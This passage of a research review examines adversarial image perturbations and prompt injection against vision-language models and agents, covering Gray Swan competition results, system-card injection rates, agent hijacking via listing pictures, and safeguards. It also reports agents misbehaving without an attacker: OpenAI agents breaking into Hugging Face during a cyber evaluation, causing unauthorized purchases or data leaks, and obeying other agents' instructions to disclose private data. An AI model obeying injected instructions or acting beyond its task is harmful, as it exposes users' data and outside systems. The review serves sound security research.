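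So an older attack seems to give a rough idea of which models are more vulnerable, even when it badly underestimates how vulnerable they are. But both attacks use the same surrogates, and a model that resembles those surrogates will do badly against both. Attacks computed on very different surrogates would better test whether the ranking reflects more than this resemblance.

How well a defence works also depends on the attack. Jia and colleagues tested six ways of cleaning each image before the model processes it, such as compressing it or smoothing out noise. The best method cut the success rate of M-Attack-V2 by more than half, from 63.8% to 29.7%, but cut that of the newest attack by less than a third, from 85.5% to 58.7%. These tests used 100 image pairs, and an attacker who knew about the cleaning might have succeeded more often.

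### What outsiders can't measure

The tests show that current closed models misdescribe many perturbed images, but not why one model does better than another. Size is one possible reason. Others are a different encoder, a lower image resolution and some adversarial training. Only the developer could compare versions of the same model with and without adversarial training.

It can also be unclear which model a study tested. Nie and colleagues reached most of their models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers. Their main results refer to Grok 4.3, but their list of exact versions includes Grok 4.1 Fast. They warn that results from one version or access point shouldn't be treated as measurements of another.

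The AI judge also adds uncertainty because its instructions are to ignore details and focus on the main subject. A description can therefore count as a success even if it retains much of the original picture. In an attack meant to make models describe a photograph of a motorboat as sheep, several models described sheep in a vehicle with a Yamaha logo. Success rates fall with stricter thresholds, and for many models they approach zero near a score of 0.9. The chosen threshold is reasonable for measuring whether an attacker can change the apparent subject of a picture, but success at that threshold is weak evidence of control over details.

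Some models described attacked images as abnormal. Seed 2.0 called one distorted and glitched, and Gemini called another a surreal composite. Seed 2.0 was also the most resistant of the 24 models, with an attack success rate of 49.2% under O-Attack, though it is unclear whether the two are connected. A model that reports a suspicious image gives its user a chance to check it, and caption scores don't measure this benefit.

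### Does reasoning at answer time help?

In many frontier models, the user or developer can set how long the model reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning might help against attacks because the model has more chances to detect a contradiction or refer back to its instructions.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes attacks less successful, mainly on text, with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, for instance, or the correct answer plus one. At any fixed level of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when attackers hid instructions in a web page. The models had no adversarial training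 for these tasks, so the improvement came from reasoning alone.

When the model did very little reasoning, however, a bit more sometimes helped the attacker, apparently because the model needed enough computation to follow the attacker's pattern. Extra reasoning also didn't clearly help when it was debatable whether a request broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues point out that reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule to an unusual case, but only if the model already has the rule and can distinguish instructions from data.

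They also ran a smaller test on images, using a version of o1 with image input. The model classified three sets of pictures: images altered in 2023 to fool Bard, the clean originals, and unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Accuracy on all three sets generally rose with more reasoning.

The result is encouraging but limited. The attacked images were more than a year old, had been made for a different model, and were not adapted to o1. The prompt also listed the possible class labels, which makes the task easier than describing a picture freely. Accuracy rose on clean images too, so some of the gain on attacked images probably reflects better classification in general.

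With newer attacks, however, Nie and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning when they tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of effort, from none to extra high. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images without reasoning and 70% with high effort. In one case, the model resisted the attack when it answered directly, but with high effort it described the scene the attacker had chosen.

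The six-point increase may be due to chance. If this test also used about 100 images, as the whole percentages suggest, the sampling error on the difference could be as large as the difference itself. A longer chain of reasoning might also make the final description clearer, which would raise its similarity score even if the model's interpretation of the image hadn't changed. It is safer to conclude that reasoning didn't help than that it made the model more vulnerable.

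This may be consistent with the earlier finding. In the arithmetic tests, the model received both the problem and the attacker's text in readable form, so it could work out which to follow. With a perturbed image, the encoder may have lost the information about the real scene before reasoning begins. If what remains looks like a coherent picture of an elephant in a river, the model has nothing to compare it with. Longer reasoning could help more with weaker attacks, which leave traces of the original scene.

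The replies to Zaremba and colleagues also suggest that the benefit depends on the conditions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that it extends to smaller open reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But they also found that longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust when the intermediate reasoning was accessible. Several developers hide the full chain of reasoning from users, so results from open models that display it may not apply to those developers' models.

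McDonald and colleagues offer the most useful explanation for the image results. They propose that reasoning helps more when the components of the attacked data are closer to what the model encountered in training, which would explain why it mostly helped VLMs that were already fairly robust. This would fit both sets of image results. The old Bard images were probably a mild attack for o1, leaving enough usable information for reasoning to help, while O-Attack at 16/255 fooled GPT-5.5 most of the time even before any reasoning. If they are right, GPT-5.5 should benefit more from reasoning at 8/255 than at 16/255, which outsiders could test with the attacks they already have.

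## Deployed systems and the harm a successful attack can do

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works, not how much damage it does. If a perturbed photograph makes LLaVA misidentify an animal in a laboratory test, no one is harmed. A similar mistake in a product that checks invoices or shops online for a customer could cost someone money. Successful attacks might therefore do the most harm on frontier models, even if those models resist attacks better than small open models do.

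For one kind of attack over a given period, the expected harm is

$$H = N \times p \times h$$

where N is the number of attacked inputs, p is the attack success rate and h is the average harm per success. Suppose attackers send 10,000 inputs to a small model and succeed 80% of the time. That makes 8,000 successes. If they send 100 million inputs to a popular product and succeed only 1% of the time, they succeed a million times. These numbers are invented, but they show how a product with a success rate 80 times lower can suffer 125 times as many successful attacks. Total harm would be equal only if each success against the small model did 125 times as much damage.

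### Why a success against a deployed system could cost more

A popular product gives attackers more targets. N is the number of attacked inputs, so it doesn't automatically grow with the number of users. But an attacker who hides instructions on a busy web page can reach every AI system that reads the page.

A successful attack can do more harm when the model has access to data and tools. An agent is a system in which a model acts through tools such as an email account or a web browser. A chatbot that only describes images can mislead its user, but an agent can also send the user's files to a stranger. Google warns of emails, documents and calendar invitations that contain instructions for an AI model to extract user data or take other unwanted actions.

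Capability also raises h when the attacker is the user. Someone who gets a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model to answer a harmful request probably gains little from the answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach its Critical level of cyber capability. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold for that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and developing working exploits without human help. If h is ten times higher for a more capable model, p has to be ten times lower to keep expected harm the same.

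Finally, all copies of a model share its weaknesses, which makes very large losses more likely even though the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a breach this year, so that the expected number of companies breached is ten. If the breaches are independent, about ten companies will suffer one, and the chance that all 1,000 do is practically zero. If all 1,000 depend on the same model and the same weakness, there is a 1% chance that all of them will.

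### What attackers achieved in public competitions

The best evidence on attacks on AI agents comes from two competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company, with support from AI developers and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 frontier models in March and April 2025. The organisers built 44 scenarios with simulated tools and offered $171,800 in prizes. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent acting as a medical clerk disclose another patient's records. The agent had access to 100 patients' records and strict orders to look up only the current user's.

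Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. All 22 models broke their rules repeatedly. Participants attacked either directly, by writing to the agent, or indirectly, by placing instructions in material the agent reads while working, such as a log file. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was larger for forbidden actions, such as unauthorized tool use, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%.

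Zou and colleagues then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced 20% to 60% of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the rates overstate what an attacker starting from nothing would achieve. They are a better estimate of what attackers could achieve once effective attacks circulate.

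More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but the relationship was weak. Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o, yet it wasn't proportionally more robust. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but quite different attack success rates. The comparison doesn't hold training fixed, so it can't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that a customer who picks the largest model for security reasons may gain little protection.

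*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, which covered only indirect attacks, on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

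The 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants still found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scored scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Across all the models, the correlation between vulnerability and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was only −0.31, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family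 and training recipe matter more than its raw capability. That would fit the text experiments in which size helped most consistently after safety training.

The competition also gives some support to the worry that models share weaknesses, since one attack template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. But transfer was very uneven. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a weak model is therefore a poor way to find text attacks on a strong one. Perturbed images computed on small CLIP encoders, however, fooled frontier models most of the time.

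Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess both. But an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. If a million agents each read 1,000 inputs a day, and attackers have tampered with one input in 100,000, the agents face 10,000 attacks a day. At a success rate of 0.5%, 50 of those attacks work. The share of inputs that attackers tamper with is the least certain number here, and no competition can measure it.

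### Hijacking an agent with one picture

Most participants in these competitions attacked with text. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah et al., 2024) tested whether a perturbed image can also make an agent act for the attacker. Its 200 tasks take place on copies of a classified advertisements site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, and can change only the picture in their own listing. The perturbation budget was 16/256, and the picture usually took up less than 5% of the page. The attacker might try to make the agent put their product in the shopping cart or misreport its price.

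Some agents use a second model, called a captioner, to describe the pictures on a page before the main model decides what to do. Wu and colleagues first attacked an agent whose captioner had open weights, which let them use PGD to alter a picture so that the captioner was more likely to describe it with the attacker's text. With GPT-4o as the main model, 92% of the descriptions carried the attacker's text, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks. With the older GPT-4V, the agent did so in 67% of tasks.

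This is one case where white-box results on small models apply directly to a frontier system. The attacker didn't need GPT-4o's secret weights, because a small open captioner described the image and GPT-4o often relied on that description. A developer could remove the captioner, but the agent would then perform somewhat worse on ordinary tasks.

When every part of the agent was closed, Wu and colleagues had to compute the picture on four CLIP encoders and transfer it to the agent. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions first, 38% of the captions followed the attacker's text, and 19% of the attacks succeeded. When GPT-4o saw only a screenshot of the page, 10% succeeded. A simulated test suggested that the picture's size on the screen explains part of the difference. With other text on the page, the attack worked 13% of the time with a 128-pixel picture in a 2,048-pixel screenshot, and 38% of the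 time with a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel screenshot. Agents that use phone apps, where one picture can fill much of the screen, may be easier to attack.

Adding models to check the agent's work makes the agent safer only if the attacker's picture can't mislead those models too. In one design, an evaluator reviews what the agent did and can trigger a second attempt. The success rate of the captioner attack fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received a clean description of the picture, but rose to 36% when it received the attacked description. In another design, where another model scores several possible actions, the rate was 26% with the clean description and 38% with the attacked one.

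Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that the best agent could do without an attack, and started each test on the page with the perturbed picture. The rates therefore measure how often the attack works once the agent has seen the picture. In ordinary use, an agent may never open that page, or may fail at the task for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### Prompt-injection rates in system cards

Developers now publish results from similar tests. The Schneier on Security post *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026) quotes the Claude Opus 5 system card's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

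| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's table, so the two sets of attacks evidently weren't equally hard, and Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's set, while Astra's was about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's. That favours Opus 5, but a third set of attacks could give a different result.

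In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that got through fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra. The smaller variants of GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Sol, with failure rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, the other GPT-5.6 variants did worse than Sol, so even the ranking of models from one developer depended on who wrote the attacks.

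Developers also differ in what they measure. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 had only one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connectors. Independent figures for Google's models come from the second Gray Swan competition. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and found that 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

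The number of attempts matters as much as the model. A single strong attack beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and 100 attempts in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and over 99% in 100. The measured rates are lower, especially at 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others and repeated attempts on those keep failing. This calculation therefore overstates the risk from a persistent attacker, but the single-attempt rate alone badly understates it.

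Results also differ between products built on the same model. Citing the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, VentureBeat reported that attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 ran as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. That is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what users meet, zero successes would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random, and the rate for attacks that nobody has invented yet could be much higher.

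Progress of this kind also has to be faster than growth in use to reduce the number of successful attacks. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the Gray Swan rate fell by a factor of 2.75. If the number of attacked inputs tripled in that time, the number of successful attacks would still rise slightly.

### Attacks by outsiders and misbehaviour without an attacker

All of these figures come from tests, and TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in production. Dziemian and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly demonstrated indirect prompt injection on production systems. These demonstrations show that real products have the weakness, but not how often criminals exploit it or what their victims lose.

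Counts of confirmed attacks would probably miss many cases even if every company published them, because an attack that leaves no trace in the agent's final answer gives the user nothing to report. Dziemian and colleagues add that the full log of an agent's actions is often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The values of N and h for deployed systems are therefore much less certain than p.

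Incidents in which an agent did damage without an attacker should be counted separately. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, the incident centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of offensive cyber tasks. OpenAI responded with a test of whether its models attack systems outside their assigned task unprompted. Training models to resist perturbed images or injected text would not obviously fix this behaviour.

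OpenAI also measures this kind of failure with ordinary office tasks that contain ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but no attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of these tests, and Astra did so in 3.4%. When the agents received a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. The tests are deliberately difficult, so these aren't rates for everyday use. If a product sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the victim may not be able to tell whether an attack or the agent's own mistake caused it.

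In another OpenAI test, an agent on a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve access it shouldn't. Sol followed such instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. The messages seem to come from other agents rather than a human attacker, but prompt injection exploits the same weakness.

### What a deployed system adds to the model

Customers use a model together with everything the developer has built around it. The usual safeguards act on different parts of the formula:

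- Filters on inputs and outputs lower p. OpenAI runs classifiers in production and leaves them out of its jailbreak tests, so those results describe only one layer of protection.
- Monitoring looks for suspicious behaviour during or after a task. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. An alarm that stops a task early lowers h, and it can also alert the developer to a new attack.
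- Limited permissions lower h even when the attack succeeds. An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward a private message to an attacker.
- Account bans lower N by stopping people who repeatedly try to get harmful help.
- Patches lower p for everyone once the developer knows about an attack, because all customers use the copy on the developer's servers.

Laboratory tests have no equivalent of account bans and patches because they usually measure a model at one moment. But bans do little against indirect injection, because an attacker who plants text on a website does not need an account with the AI developer.

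Limiting an agent's permissions may be the most dependable safeguard, since it doesn't require recognizing an attack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft system called FIDES that tracks where information comes from and uses fixed rules to control where it may go. But an agent with few permissions is also less useful. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that isolate untrusted inputs and constrain what an agent can do, because training alone is unlikely to eliminate attacks that work across many models.

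Testing a model without its safeguards can greatly overstate the risk of the deployed product. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, a roughly 60-fold difference. The rate without safeguards is the fairer one to compare with a small open model that was also tested without them, but it describes a system that no browser customer uses.

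Safeguards don't always help that much. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, they only lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from newer safeguards, how much from the setting and how much from the larger number of attempts.

Testing the model alone can also understate the risk. Such a test leaves out the other components, and Wu and colleagues found that an open captioner was easier to exploit than GPT-4o's own vision. The test may use a fixed set of old attacks, while real attackers invent new ones and try again when they fail. A short test also gives the model less untrusted material to read than a long working session would. The developer's own product may have protections that other products built on the same model lack. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety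 instructions on claude.ai than through the API without such instructions. A company that builds on the API has to supply its own safety instructions.

The developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. Google DeepMind (2025) describes defence against indirect prompt injection as an ongoing process of layering and testing safeguards. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection far from solved, particularly as models take more actions in the real world. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

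### Do real attackers compute perturbations?

Attackers may not bother with perturbed images, which weakens the harm argument for studying them. Apruzzese and colleagues express this view in the title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They worked with people from industry and couldn't identify an attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

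*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Attackers don't have the detector's gradients and can't freely query it. The features of network traffic also depend on each other, so changing one disturbs others. Simple changes made without knowledge of the model are easier.

VLMs mostly lack the obstacles that protect intrusion detectors from attack. An attacker can change each pixel of an image separately, and anyone can query a commercial chatbot. Attackers can also get usable gradients from open CLIP encoders and compute transfer attacks on them with little hardware.

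The argument that attackers have simpler means is harder to dismiss. In tests by Wu and colleagues, plain text in the attacker's listing hijacked the GPT-4o agent in 40% of tasks, more than any image attack did. An attacker who can write text has little reason to compute a perturbation, unless a moderator would notice the text. A perturbed product photo looks innocent, and the seller can deny knowing about the perturbation. Perturbed images therefore seem most useful where people check what others post, which is only part of the threat to deployed systems.

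An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests computed transfer attacks on a malware detector in use, and addresses the objection that real attackers wouldn't compute them. It considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps whichever works best. This takes more attempts than a gradient-guided search but looks for the same weaknesses, so a patient attacker could use it to defeat a system that today fails only against gradient-based attacks.

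The lack of known image attacks is also weaker evidence that they are rare than it might seem, because a victim who sees nothing odd about a picture has no reason to have it examined. But most of the evidence of danger to deployed agents concerns written instructions. Adversarial training of an image encoder against perturbations of up to 4/255 or 8/255 would not protect against instructions that reach the model as text, so a developer who wanted to reduce harm quickly would probably start by training the model to resist prompt injection and restricting its permissions.

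### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models also complicate the claim that attacks on deployed frontier systems can do the most harm. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies, ban a user or force anyone to install a fix. Anyone can run the model without filters, and an attacker can use its gradients to design attacks for as long as people keep running it.

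The formula needs a time period, and over a long one either a closed product or an open model could have more successful attacks. Suppose a closed product receives a million attacked inputs a day, a new attack works on 1% of them, and the developer fixes the weakness after a week. The attack succeeds 70,000 times. If an open model receives only 10,000 attacked inputs a day, but the attack works on half of them and the copies stay in use for three years, it succeeds about 5.5 million times. This example overstates the closed product's advantage, because attackers will find another weakness after the first one, and some companies that run open models will switch to newer versions or add their own filters.

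The competition results make the long period more worrying, because attacks that beat the most robust closed model also worked on the open-weight models, often more than half the time. A developer that learns of such an attack can protect its own customers within days, but companies running older open models may never hear of it.

Whether open or closed models do more harm then depends mostly on h. When an attack leads to stolen data or unwanted purchases, h depends on what the agent can access. An open model with access to a company's email can do as much damage as a closed one with the same access. When a misuser gets harmful help from a model, h depends on the model's capabilities. A small open VLM gives a misuser little help, however easy it is to attack. An open model with Astra's cyber skills would be far more dangerous than Astra behind its safeguards, because a misuser could permanently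 remove its refusals and nobody could withdraw it.
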